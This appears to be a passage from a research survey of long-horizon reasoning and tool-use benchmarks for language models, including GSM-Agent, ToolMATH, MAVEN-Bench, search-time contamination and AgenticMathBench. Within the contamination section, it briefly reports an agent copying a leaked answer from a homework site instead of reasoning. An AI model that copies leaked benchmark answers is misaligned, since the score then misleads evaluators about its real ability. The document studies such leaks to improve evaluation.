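With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake therefore did not count twice, but accuracy still declined from turn to turn.

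To separate the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, they then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to a history of the same length lowered it further. The researchers use the term *self-conditioning* for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Very large models largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns, but not the effect of errors.

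Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded them for correct results rather than for continuing a pattern. It may also be because the setup deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, so they worked on each turn afresh.

Reasoning also made much longer chains possible. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this would mean roughly one error in 10,000 steps.

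A model's earlier work can also make its later steps less successful outside such artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

### Lost results and token limits

A model may also fail because it loses a result that it needs later. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of their task separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding two given numbers. They got slightly worse over time at adding given numbers to a running total. Models did much worse on the full task, which combines the look-up with the running total, because they had difficulty keeping track of a result while doing something else.

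*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured such losses directly. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared earlier.

The model's count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The chance of a first mistake in flagging codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. The model did not get worse at spotting codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, but it missed many that had appeared 150 or more steps earlier, and it increasingly flagged new codes as old ones. Addition mistakes stayed fairly level, though they may have risen modestly.

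The model counted reliably only when nothing disturbed the count. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, but there was no clear effect on its additions. In another experiment, Serval raised one count in the model's history by 10, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before each record returned the model to the correct count within two steps. The same reminder prevented every counting error in a further 20 runs with irrelevant text, while 15 of the 20 runs without it had errors. Supplying the correct count was enough to fix the problem, so losing the count must have been the cause, at least for this small model.

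Lost results explain less of the decline in *R-HORIZON*, where mistakes within the individual problems increased much faster than mistakes in the links between them. A model did lose a result in one chain. It found 809 for the token game, but then restated the walking problem without the number of hours it was supposed to work out from 809, and decided that the problem was unsolvable.

R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy was still below the prediction when one prompt contained several unrelated problems, and linking the problems lowered it further. Passing on wrong answers can't explain the extra loss, because one wrong answer fails the whole set whether or not the problems are linked.

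Running out of tokens was not the main cause either. Most models in that experiment could write 64,000 tokens, and the researchers counted cut-off answers separately. R1-Qwen-7B typically made its mistakes after 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and a related 32-billion-parameter model after 8,000 to 10,000. The models did put too much effort into the early problems and too little into the late ones, and they often stopped after answering only some of the questions.

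AgentCoMa had a much tighter limit of 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some models that reason at length. But Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length, also fell from 90% on both halves to 73% on the combination.

To check whether question length explained the gap, Alazraki and colleagues added the irrelevant quantities to the judgement questions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on those questions fell only from 93.9% to 91.7%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.1% to 62.8%, so the extra text may account for a good part of the gap in small models.

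### Unfamiliar tasks

If models fail on chains because they have rarely been trained on them, training on chains should help even when it does not make them better at single problems. R-HORIZON tested this by training R1-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning on different kinds of problem.

Training on single problems raised a model's accuracy on single MATH500 problems from 93.6% to 95.6%, but lowered its accuracy on chains of eight from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on chains of four instead raised its single-problem accuracy only to 94.6%, but raised its accuracy on chains of eight to 50.6%. Compounding of single-problem errors alone would give 64%, so training on chains shrank the gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 47 points to about 14.

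This is good evidence that most of the original gap came from a lack of practice, but it is less clear what the model needed to practise. Models trained on chains also wrote shorter solutions and divided their tokens more sensibly, so they may have learned to manage a long answer rather than to combine results.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents. After training on four-stage tasks, a version of Qwen3-1.7B completed all the four-stage tasks, but only 25% of eight-stage tasks and no 16-stage tasks. The researchers also gave the model a correct record of the earlier stages and tested only its next action. In the eight-stage tasks, its accuracy after the fourth stage was 68.8%.

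Four such stages in a row would succeed about 22% of the time ($0.688^4$), close to the 25% the model achieved. The later stages were harder for the model even with a perfect history, and the errors compounded. This is enough to explain the failures without assuming that the model's own earlier mistakes made it worse at later stages.

Training at the tested length largely removed the problem, and accuracy on 16-stage tasks with a correct history reached 99.4%. Longer tasks also contained more accumulated material, so the experiment does not show whether the model had needed training on more stages or on more material.

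According to *The Horizon Gap*, no theory yet predicts how fast a model's performance will fall as tasks get longer. The newest models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates events in three-dimensional worlds. GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. This is not a mathematics test, and without a prediction from single-step accuracy, the decline could be due to ordinary compounding of errors. But GPT-6 Astra declined much less in the Codex CLI coding harness, so the length of chain a model can handle depends partly on the software around it.

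## What changes when the model must search or call tools?

If a model's accuracy falls when it has to search or call tools for the same problems, the mathematics can't be the reason. It is hard to isolate the effect of the tools, though, because they come with new instructions, a different budget and extra software, any of which can also change the score.

### School problems with the facts removed

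Zhu and colleagues built GSM-Agent for this kind of comparison. They had a language model split each GSM8K problem into a question and its premises, then write a separate document for each premise, such as a receipt or an inventory log. The full collection has 7,323 problems and 32,315 documents, or about 4.4 documents per problem, all in one database.

Problems can become ambiguous when they share a database. If Alice spends 5 dollars on ice cream in one problem and 20 dollars on a book in another, the question "How much did Alice spend in total?" no longer has a single answer. The researchers therefore added dates to distinguish problems whose characters share a name, and they named characters who had no name. They also removed the main character's name from the text of 30% of the documents, so that a model can't find everything by searching for that name.

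The model receives only the question and two tools. One searches the database and returns the five documents closest in meaning to the query. The other fetches the next five results, up to a total of 100 per search. The grader checks the final number.

For comparison, the researchers put the question and all its documents directly in the prompt. They had kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve in this form, so stronger models should solve nearly all of them. When GPT-5 had to search for the documents, its accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points, to 67%. DeepSeek-V3's fell by about 80 points, to 19%. o3 scored highest, at 68%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

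The models may not account for the whole loss. Twelve percent of the tasks were not solved by any model. Some of those tasks may be hard, but others may be faulty, for example because the search engine ranks a necessary document too low for any reasonable query to find it.

GPT-5 answered 67% of tasks correctly but found all the relevant documents in only 52%, so in at least 15% it gave the right answer with a document missing. It may have inferred the missing number from other documents, not needed it, or remembered the original problem. In one GSM8K problem, for example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April. The researchers gave new names only to unnamed characters, so Natalia kept her name, and a model that had memorised the problem could recall the 48 without opening a document.

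Running the same questions with an empty database would show how often a model can do this. Anthropic tried something similar with BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without them, according to *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's results. It probably answered some questions correctly without tools because it had seen the answers in training.

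A model can also find every document and still answer incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues prompted some models to continue whenever they tried to stop searching. Kimi K2 then found all the documents in 44% of tasks, up from 24%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick found all the documents in 32% of tasks and answered 13% correctly, so in at least 19% of tasks it had every document and got the answer wrong.

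### The same model with a different setup

The table gives GSM-Agent scores for several models under the default setup and three variations. The first variation adds worked examples to the prompt, the second uses a weaker search engine, and the third uses a database one sixteenth the size.

| Model | Default | Worked examples | Weaker search engine | Smaller database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 67% | 56% | 80% |
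| GPT-5 | 67% | 57% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 56% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 37% | 23% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 42% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 23% | 18% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19% | 52% | – | – |

Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 52% when the prompt included worked examples. With the default prompt, Claude models often responded with requests for the missing information, which would be sensible in a conversation, but no user was there to reply. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the required format in 33% of tasks with the default prompt and in all of them with the new prompt. It also made about nine searches per task with the new prompt, up from two or three.

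The same change lowered GPT-5's score by 10 points, although GPT-5 also searched more. GPT-5 therefore led Claude 4 Sonnet by 48 points with one prompt and by about 5 with the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored below 1% with every prompt the researchers tried, because it uses a different format for tool calls. They left it out of the main comparison because its score would have reflected the format difference rather than its reasoning.

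The search engine also affected the scores. It uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. With the weakest of the three embedding models, o3 fell by 12 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15, and Kimi K2 went from one point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16 points ahead of it. These results don't support Zhu and colleagues' own conclusion that the choice of embedding model had only a marginal effect and did not change the order of the models.

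Reducing the size of the database more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. The smaller version also has fewer problems, which makes the comparison less exact, but a 29-point gain is too large to dismiss. The arithmetic was at the level of a school word problem in every column. GPT-5's 33-point loss therefore comes from searching a particular database with a particular search engine and prompt, and other setups would give different figures.

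### Going back to an earlier search

Zhu and colleagues also looked for habits that distinguish successful searchers. They sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning, such as grocery receipts or youth sports statistics, and assigned each search to the group closest to its query. Each step then counts as one of three things:

- *Exploration* is a search in a group that the model has not visited before.
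- *Exploitation* is another step in the same group, including a request for the next page of results.
- *Revisiting* is a return to an earlier group after leaving it.

Suppose a model searches for the price of Laura's flour, asks for the next page, searches for her pan, and then searches for flour again. If flour and pans are in different groups, these steps count, in order, as exploration, exploitation, exploration and a revisit. The exploration ratio is 50%, and the exploitation and revisit ratios are 25% each.

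Models with higher revisit ratios tended to be more accurate. About 25% of o3's steps were revisits, compared with 0.6% of GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that revisiting is a core skill in such tasks. However, a model needs at least three steps to leave a group and come back, and GPT-4o averaged fewer than two. A low revisit ratio may therefore mean only that a model stopped early.

To test the idea more directly, the researchers added a revisit tool. It worked exactly like the ordinary search tool, but the instructions told the model to use it for returning to earlier queries. The results were mixed:

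| Model | Default | With the revisit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 11% |

Llama 4 Maverick's score probably fell because it followed the required format in only 25% of tasks after the change, down from 97% before.

Even where scores rose, it is doubtful that revisiting was the cause. Kimi K2 did just as well when the prompt told it to think more. An "explore" tool, which encouraged new queries instead of old ones, raised DeepSeek-V3 to 28%, the same as the revisit tool. With both tools, DeepSeek-V3 reached 42%, though none of its steps was a revisit. When made to keep searching, Kimi K2 scored only 40%, even though 32% of its steps were revisits, a larger share than o3's. Extra instructions of almost any kind may have helped by getting models that usually stopped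 after one or two searches to put more effort into the task.

### Tools that a strong model doesn't need

A model may also have to choose the right tool from a list. *ToolMATH* tests this with problems from the MATH dataset. A language model turned steps from the worked solutions into small Python programs to serve as tools, such as one that adds two vectors. After checks and repairs, the collection had 7,699 questions and 12,369 tools. The model being tested sees each tool's name, description and required inputs, but not its code.

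The tools made from a question's own solution are its *reference tools* (or "gold tools", as the researchers call them). Tools from other questions serve as *distractors*, with five levels of similarity. Level 1 distractors come from a different branch of mathematics, Level 2 from anywhere in the collection, and Level 3 from the same branch. Level 4 uses the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to those of the reference tools, and Level 5 prioritizes tools that share the most mathematical keywords with the reference tools. A question can have between 5 and 50 distractors.

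The model gets one of three tool catalogs, which contain the reference tools only, the reference tools mixed with distractors, or distractors only. Distractors can still be useful. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to calculate 2a + 3b for complex numbers a and b without the reference tools. It treated them as vectors, called the vector-addition tool four times and got the right answer.

Besides overall accuracy, the researchers use these measures:

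- *Tool-call rate* is the share of questions on which the model makes at least one valid tool call.
- *Tool accuracy* is accuracy on those questions, and *no-tool accuracy* is accuracy on the questions that the model answers without a valid call.
- *Adaptability* is the share of questions solved with the reference tools that the model still solves when Level 1 distractors replace them.
- *Robustness* is the share that it still solves when distractors join the reference tools.
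- *Tool connectivity* is how well accuracy holds up as the number of tool calls in a run increases.

The table shows overall accuracy, with the tool-call rate in brackets. The catalogs with distractors contained five of them, from Level 3.

| Model | Reference tools only | Reference tools and distractors | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% (3.9%) | 99.2% (5.1%) | 99.0% (0.3%) |
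| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% (5.4%) | 99.0% (18.9%) | 98.9% (17.6%) |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% (65.6%) | 97.8% (67.8%) | 97.8% (15.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% (89.1%) | 60.6% (75.6%) | 56.3% (69.0%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.9% (86.4%) | 55.3% (86.2%) | 49.8% (67.2%) |

GPT-5 solved 99.2% of the questions while calling a tool on only 3.9% of them. Its score therefore contains almost no information about how well it uses tools. If $r$ is the tool-call rate and the model answers every question, then

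$$\text{accuracy} = r \times \text{tool accuracy} + (1-r) \times \text{no-tool accuracy}.$$

GPT-5 correctly answered every question on which it used a tool. If it had got all of those questions wrong, its overall accuracy would have fallen by less than four points, to about 95%. Its accuracy on this test therefore depends little on how well it uses tools. Similarly, someone who can work out 4 × 3 + 5 in their head will get it right whether or not they can use a calculator.

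Adaptability has the same weakness. GPT-5 solved 99.2% of questions with reference tools and 99.0% with Level 3 distractors, so it must have kept at least 99% of its successes. But it had hardly used the reference tools, so this result is weak evidence that it adapts well when tools are missing. Among the smaller models, adaptability with Level 1 distractors was 65% for Qwen2.5-7B, 60% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3 8B.

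Some of the figures for smaller models also need caution. With distractors only, GPT-4o mini has an overall accuracy of 49.8%, but an average of its tool accuracy (40.8%) and no-tool accuracy (39.7%) can't be higher than both.

### Why accuracy with tools is a biased comparison

Tool accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a model's tool use. It excludes the questions that the model answered without help, and because the model controls when it calls a tool, the remaining questions may be mostly ones that are hard for it.

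Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. A model answers all the easy ones correctly without tools. It uses tools on the hard ones and gets 7 right, but would have gotten 4 right without them. Tools therefore raised its accuracy on the hard questions from 40% to 70%. But its accuracy is 70% on the questions where it used tools and 100% on the rest, so comparing these two figures makes tools appear to lower its accuracy by 30 points.

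With reference tools only, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 90.4% accurate when it called a tool and 99.7% accurate when it didn't. The tools may have misled it, or it may have called them only on the hardest questions, and the two accuracies are consistent with either explanation. Comparing accuracy with tools between models is also difficult, because each model calls tools on a different set of questions. GPT-5 was 100% accurate when it called a tool, but it did so on only 3.9% of the questions, while Claude 4.6 was 97.9% accurate and called tools on 65.6% of them.

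Tool connectivity is open to the same bias, because the model also chooses how many calls to make. GPT-5 stayed near 100% for as many calls as it made, but it made few. The researchers warn that this result reflects GPT-5's tendency to avoid long chains of tool calls, and doesn't show that it would remain accurate if it had to make them.

The fairer method is for researchers to decide when tools are available and to ask every question with and without them. *ToolMATH* includes a baseline without tools for this purpose. On questions that need four dependent steps, reference tools raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 40% to 78% but did not clearly help GPT-4o mini, which scored 86% without them and 83% with them.

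A harder subset, ToolMATH-Hard, has 329 questions for which the automatic method produced no usable tools, so people wrote 362 by hand. The tools helped GPT-4o mini on long problems and apparently hurt it on some shorter ones. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 59% on seven-step problems but fell from 42% to 23% on four-step problems. The groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The detailed results for this subset come from three small, old models, so they don't show whether a current model would need the tools.

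### One tool call at a time

A benchmark can also measure the tool use of a model that doesn't need tools by forbidding it from working without them. *MAVEN* (Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAVEN-Bench, which has 100 problem templates from mathematics and physics. Each model attempts one version of each template. It must do all its calculations through tools and may make only one call per turn. To differentiate At³ − Bt² + Ct, for example, it has to send the expression to a symbolic algebra tool and wait for 3At² − 2Bt + C, even if it could write down the answer immediately. It must also end with a fixed completion signal.

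An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, reads the record of each run and awards up to 70 points for tool use, 20 for correct results and 10 for approach, which includes checking intermediate results. The researchers also report accuracy, the percentage of problems the model completes successfully. A run that breaks the rules does not count as a clean success, even if an evaluator can infer the intended action.

| Model | Accuracy | Judge's score out of 100 |
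|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 94.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 57% | 92.4 |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 88.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 48% | 88.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43% | 88.0 |
| o4-mini | 38% | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 61.1 |

The judge gives 70 of its 100 points for tool use, so a model can score highly and still fail many problems. GPT-OSS-120b averaged 88.9 points but completed fewer than half of the problems. Accuracy also fell as problems needed more steps, which we would expect from compounding errors alone.

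GPT-5 came last in this group, although it had one of the best scores on GSM-Agent. Kimi K2 trailed GPT-5 by 29 points on GSM-Agent but led it by 25 on this test. Both tests require tools, so a model's rank on one agentic test may be a poor predictor of its rank on another.

GPT-5's low score is weak evidence that it can't do the mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that the one-call rule may put some models at a disadvantage, and they saw rule violations especially among strong models that usually run with fewer restrictions. They don't say how many of GPT-5's failures were rule violations. They also built a harness, MAVEN, that breaks the problem into small tasks, stores the results, checks each one and revises steps that fail. GPT-5 scored 66% on the same benchmark with this harness, so more than half of its successes there depended on help organising the work.

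Other models also improved with the harness. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 48% to 71%, Grok 4 from 55% to 69%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 6% to 54%. The same team designed the harness and the benchmark, and both reward explicit checking, so the gains may be smaller on other teams' tests. With 100 problems, each score has a standard error of around 5 points. GPT-5's gain of 34 points is much larger than that, but the one-point difference between GPT-OSS-120b with the harness (71%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it (70%) is too small to be meaningful.

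The results don't include a run in which GPT-5 attempts the same 100 problems with no restrictions. If it scored 95% that way, nearly all of its failures would be due to the protocol, whereas a score of 40% would mean that most were due to the mathematics and physics. All the models in the table are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### The same exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many academic subjects. Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent model, scored 56.8% on it without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The gain of 7.9 points is almost 200 questions, and its standard error is at most about 1.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

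Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later, scored 59.0% without tools, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. On this exam, tools therefore made a bigger difference than moving to the newer model did. Both models are now out of date. Anthropic released their successors in November 2026, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In the "with tools" condition, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also use up to 3 million tokens, with the harness condensing its history every 50,000 tokens. The extra correct answers might come from looking up facts, calculating more reliably or working for longer. Separating these explanations would take more conditions, such as one with code but no web access. The overall scores also don't show how much of the gain was in mathematics.

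### Finding the answer on the web

A model with web access can often find a public benchmark's answers online during the test, even if it didn't see them in training.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak. In the mildest, a search returns links to a benchmark's own pages, such as a dataset repository. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source but not the answer. In the most serious, the page also contains the answer. In one run, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer to a medical question on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer.

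The researchers ran this agent on six medical tests with web search off and on. On 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, search raised its accuracy from 15.4% (23 correct answers) to 24.8% (37). Their detection method found a full answer leak on only three of the questions, so copying from such leaks can explain at most three of the 14 additional correct answers, unless the method missed some. In a check on another test, the method caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified.

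Leaks were much more common on MedMCQA, an older collection of medical exam questions that many websites have copied. The agent found the full answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, almost a quarter. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, also visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another medical test.

The researchers estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4%. To get such figures, they compare questions with and without a leak and assume that the two groups are equally difficult, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 84% when it had seen only links to benchmark pages, but 62% when it had also found the text of the question without an answer. Finding a question's text should not make the question harder to answer, so the groups probably differed in difficulty from the start. The same bias affects tool accuracy in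 ToolMATH.

These are medical tests, but public mathematics contests carry the same risk. GSM-Agent, ToolMATH and MAVEN-Bench avoid it by giving models a closed set of documents or tools.

When Anthropic tests models on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocks websites known to discuss the questions, which it lists in an appendix to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the tests of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 also read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. A blocklist can miss pages, which makes the score too high. Marking every leaked answer wrong can make the score too low, because the model might have solved some of those questions by itself. Repeating those questions with the leaking pages blocked would avoid that second error.

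Wang and colleagues recommend private or newly written questions, published records of what an agent searched for and read, and isolated environments where the agent cannot open benchmark pages. If the environment uses a fixed collection of web pages, researchers can also search those pages for the test questions before testing the model, and remove any page that contains an answer.

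## How can agentic ability be split into parts and scored?

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether an agent made a bad plan, carried out a good plan badly, or missed a mistake that it could have fixed. Testing each part of the agent's work separately can help tell these apart. *From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang et al., August 2026) introduces AgenticMathBench, which takes this approach with 11,265 items. The items vary in the mathematical ability they require and the function that ability serves in an agent.

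### The abilities and the three functions

The researchers collected abilities from earlier papers, dropped those that few people had studied, and revised the list with three mathematical researchers and two experienced university teachers. The result has three levels:

- *Basic abilities* are recognizing symbols, understanding concepts and calculating.
- *Advanced abilities* are spatial perception, formalization (translating a statement into a formal language such as Lean), deductive and inductive reasoning, and mathematical modeling.
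- *Meta-cognitive abilities* are applying theorems, self-reflection and learning new knowledge.

The planning tasks also use an eleventh label, for constructing proofs and disproofs.

The three functions are planning, action and feedback. A plan is an ordered list

$$\pi = [(a_1, g_1), (a_2, g_2), \ldots, (a_T, g_T)],$$

where each $a$ is an ability and each $g$ is the goal of that step. A plan for Laura's shopping could have two entries. The first would be modeling, with the goal of writing the total as four bags of flour plus a pan. The second would be calculation, with the goal of working out 4 × 3 + 5. A planning task scores only this list, so a model can earn full marks without ever reaching 17.

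Action means carrying out one step that needs one ability. Feedback means reading all or part of a trajectory and deciding whether it is correct, what kind of error it contains and what to do next.

AgenticMathBench does not involve tool use or test memory. The model answers each item in a single response, so its answer cannot affect a later item. By this report's definition, every item is an isolated problem about one part of an agent's work.

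Kuang and colleagues chose this design to measure what a model itself contributes to an agent. Separate items let them examine one ability at a time, whereas a complete agent's trajectory shows all the abilities at once, mixed with the effects of the harness. Some of the action items, such as calculation and formalization, stand in for work that a real agent would pass to a tool.

The researchers left out memory because it is hard to match to any particular mathematical ability and to test in a controlled way. The benchmark also doesn't test learning new knowledge, because that depends on memory. They plan to add tests of memory and repeated tool use in a later version.

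### Testing one ability at a time

About 80% of the items test action. They cover eight abilities, and the feedback tasks cover self-reflection.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol recognition | Transcribe an image of a handwritten formula | 1,022 |
| Concept understanding | List the concepts needed to prove a theorem | 1,099 |
| Calculation | Work out a number or an expression | 1,328 |
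| Spatial perception | List the facts in a geometry problem, such as which lines are perpendicular | 1,139 |
| Formalization | Write a mathematical statement in Lean | 1,140 |
| Deductive and inductive reasoning | Outline the steps of a proof | 1,096 |
| Mathematical modeling | Turn a word problem into variables and equations | 1,106 |
| Theorem application | Prove a statement with the help of given theorems | 1,135 |

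One modeling item describes a bus with 26 children on board and 38 more getting on. The expected answer defines variables for the children at the start, the children who board and the total. It sets the first to 26 and the second to 38, makes the total equal to their sum, and names the total as the quantity to find. An answer of just 64 solves the problem but leaves out the required equations.

The researchers took the items from public datasets and converted them to a common format. For the modeling and reasoning items, a language model wrote reference answers, because the original datasets contained only solutions or proofs.

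An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores most of the answers and even assesses whether a Lean statement looks well formed. When people scored 100 outputs from the planning and feedback tasks, the judge's scores matched theirs 85% of the time. The judge tended to accept borderline answers.

The action scores vary widely between abilities. Gemini 3 Pro got 88.7% of the calculations right and GPT-5.2 got 77.4%, but GPT-5.2 did better at turning word problems into correct equations (88.9% against 84.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly transcribed 82.6% of the handwritten formulas but scored only 12.3 out of 100 on spatial perception, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.3.

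Listing the concepts behind a theorem was hard for every model, and the highest score was Gemini 3 Pro's 56.0. Kuang and colleagues conclude that many failures in action come from misunderstood concepts rather than from arithmetic. The evidence for this is mixed, because GPT-5.2 scored only 51.9 for its lists of concepts, yet the judge accepted 99.8% of its explanations of the same theorems.

### From 1,372 problems to 237 trajectories

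The planning and feedback items need examples of an agent at work. To produce these examples, the researchers began with 1,627 problems from recent Olympiads and other competitions. Two people independently marked which abilities each problem required, discussed their disagreements and dropped any problem they could not agree on. The researchers then removed proof-only problems because they have no final answer to check. This left 1,372 candidates.

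An agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro attempted these problems. It first wrote a plan that listed the abilities it would need, the task for each and their order. It then carried out the plan one step at a time, checking each result and changing the remaining steps if necessary. Later checks removed most of the trajectories.

| Stage | Text only | With images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
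| Candidate problems | 1,236 | 136 | 1,372 |
| Final answer correct | 283 | 36 | 319 |
| Approved by human checkers | 243 | 25 | 268 |
| At least two steps and two abilities | 217 | 20 | 237 |

The first check removed the 77% of candidate trajectories in which the agent's final answer was wrong. Two people then compared each remaining trajectory with a reference solution and kept it only if they judged its steps complete, its logic consistent and its reasoning valid. They rejected 51 of the 319 trajectories (16%), even though all of them ended in the right answer. Checking only the final answers would have put these flawed solutions into the benchmark as examples to follow.

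The last check removed trajectories that were too simple to test planning. The remaining 237 are still short, and 69% have four or five steps. They also come only from problems that this agent could solve, fewer than a quarter of the candidates.

Public competition problems may already be in a model's training data. The researchers mainly argue that a memorized final answer helps little when the correct response to an item is a plan, a next step or the location of a mistake.

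### Planning all at once and one step at a time

There are three planning tasks. The simplest, with 221 items, asks which abilities a problem requires. Suppose the reference answer for Laura's shopping is modeling and calculation, and a model names both but adds concept understanding and theorem application. Its *recall*, the share of the required abilities that it named, is 100%. Its *precision*, the share of the named abilities that are required, is 50%. The F1 score combines the two:

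$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialized in mathematics, behaved similarly. Its recall was 97.5% and its precision 50.6%, so it found nearly all the required abilities by naming about twice as many as were required. GPT-5.2 was more selective, with a precision of 76.0% and a recall of 75.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1 score, 78.8.

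In the second task, the model writes a whole plan for each of the 237 trajectories. The judge compares this plan with the reference and scores its logic, goals and coverage of the necessary steps. A plan that uses a different approach can still score well.

In the third task, the model sees the beginning of a trajectory and has to name the ability and goal of the next step. The researchers cut each trajectory at 20%, 50% and 80% of its length. With a ten-step trajectory, the model would see two steps and propose the third, see five and propose the sixth, and see eight and propose the ninth. Three cuts in each of 237 trajectories would give 711 items, but there are only 609, probably because some cuts in the shortest trajectories fall in the same place.

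Half of the next-step score depends on naming the same ability as the reference. The other half depends on how close the stated goal is in meaning to the reference goal.

In one item, the trajectory has rearranged an equation, factored it into two linear parts and noted that their product is zero. The next step should be to consider each factor separately and list the whole-number solutions it allows. For example, if the equation were $(x-2)(y+3) = 0$, the separate cases would be $x = 2$ and $y = -3$. Several models instead multiplied the factors out again, which undid the previous step. Others jumped to a final answer or began an unrelated manipulation, such as completing the square.

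On problems without images, GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 on whole plans, the highest of 11 models, but only 41.0 on next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 and 49.4, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.2 and 34.2. Kuang and colleagues conclude that many models can write a plan in advance but have trouble adapting it once work is under way. They regard this as a central weakness because an agent has to adapt after every result it receives.

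Five of the 11 models are exceptions to this pattern, scoring higher on next steps than on whole plans. The two tasks also use different scoring methods.

### Finding the mistake in a limit

The feedback tasks also come in three kinds. The model has to decide whether a trajectory is correct (506 items), find the first error and name its type (347 items), or propose a repair (280 items).

One of the error-finding items asks for the limit of $(e^x - 1 - x)/x^2$ as $x$ tends to 0. Setting $x$ to 0 gives 0/0, which has no value. L'Hôpital's rule helps in such cases. If the top and bottom of a fraction both tend to 0, one can replace each with its derivative, and if the new fraction has a limit, the original has the same one. Using the rule twice gives

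$$\lim_{x\to 0}\frac{e^x-1-x}{x^2} = \lim_{x\to 0}\frac{e^x-1}{2x} = \lim_{x\to 0}\frac{e^x}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A rough check agrees with this, since at $x = 0.1$ the original fraction is about 0.517. The trajectory in the item goes wrong on the second use of the rule:

1. Substituting 0 gives 0/0, so L'Hôpital's rule applies.
2. The derivative of the top is $e^x - 1$.
3. The derivative of the bottom is $2x$.
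4. The rule applies again, and the derivative of $2x$ is 1.
5. Substituting 0 gives a limit of 1.

The first error is in step 4, because the derivative of $2x$ is 2. Step 5 follows correctly from step 4, since $e^0/1$ is 1. But one model that Kuang and colleagues tested placed the first error in step 5. It accepted both uses of the rule and recommended recalculating the final limit.

That advice would not have fixed the error. An agent that repeated step 5 would divide $e^0$ by 1 and get 1 again. To reach the right answer, it would have to go back to step 4, change the derivative to 2 and recalculate.

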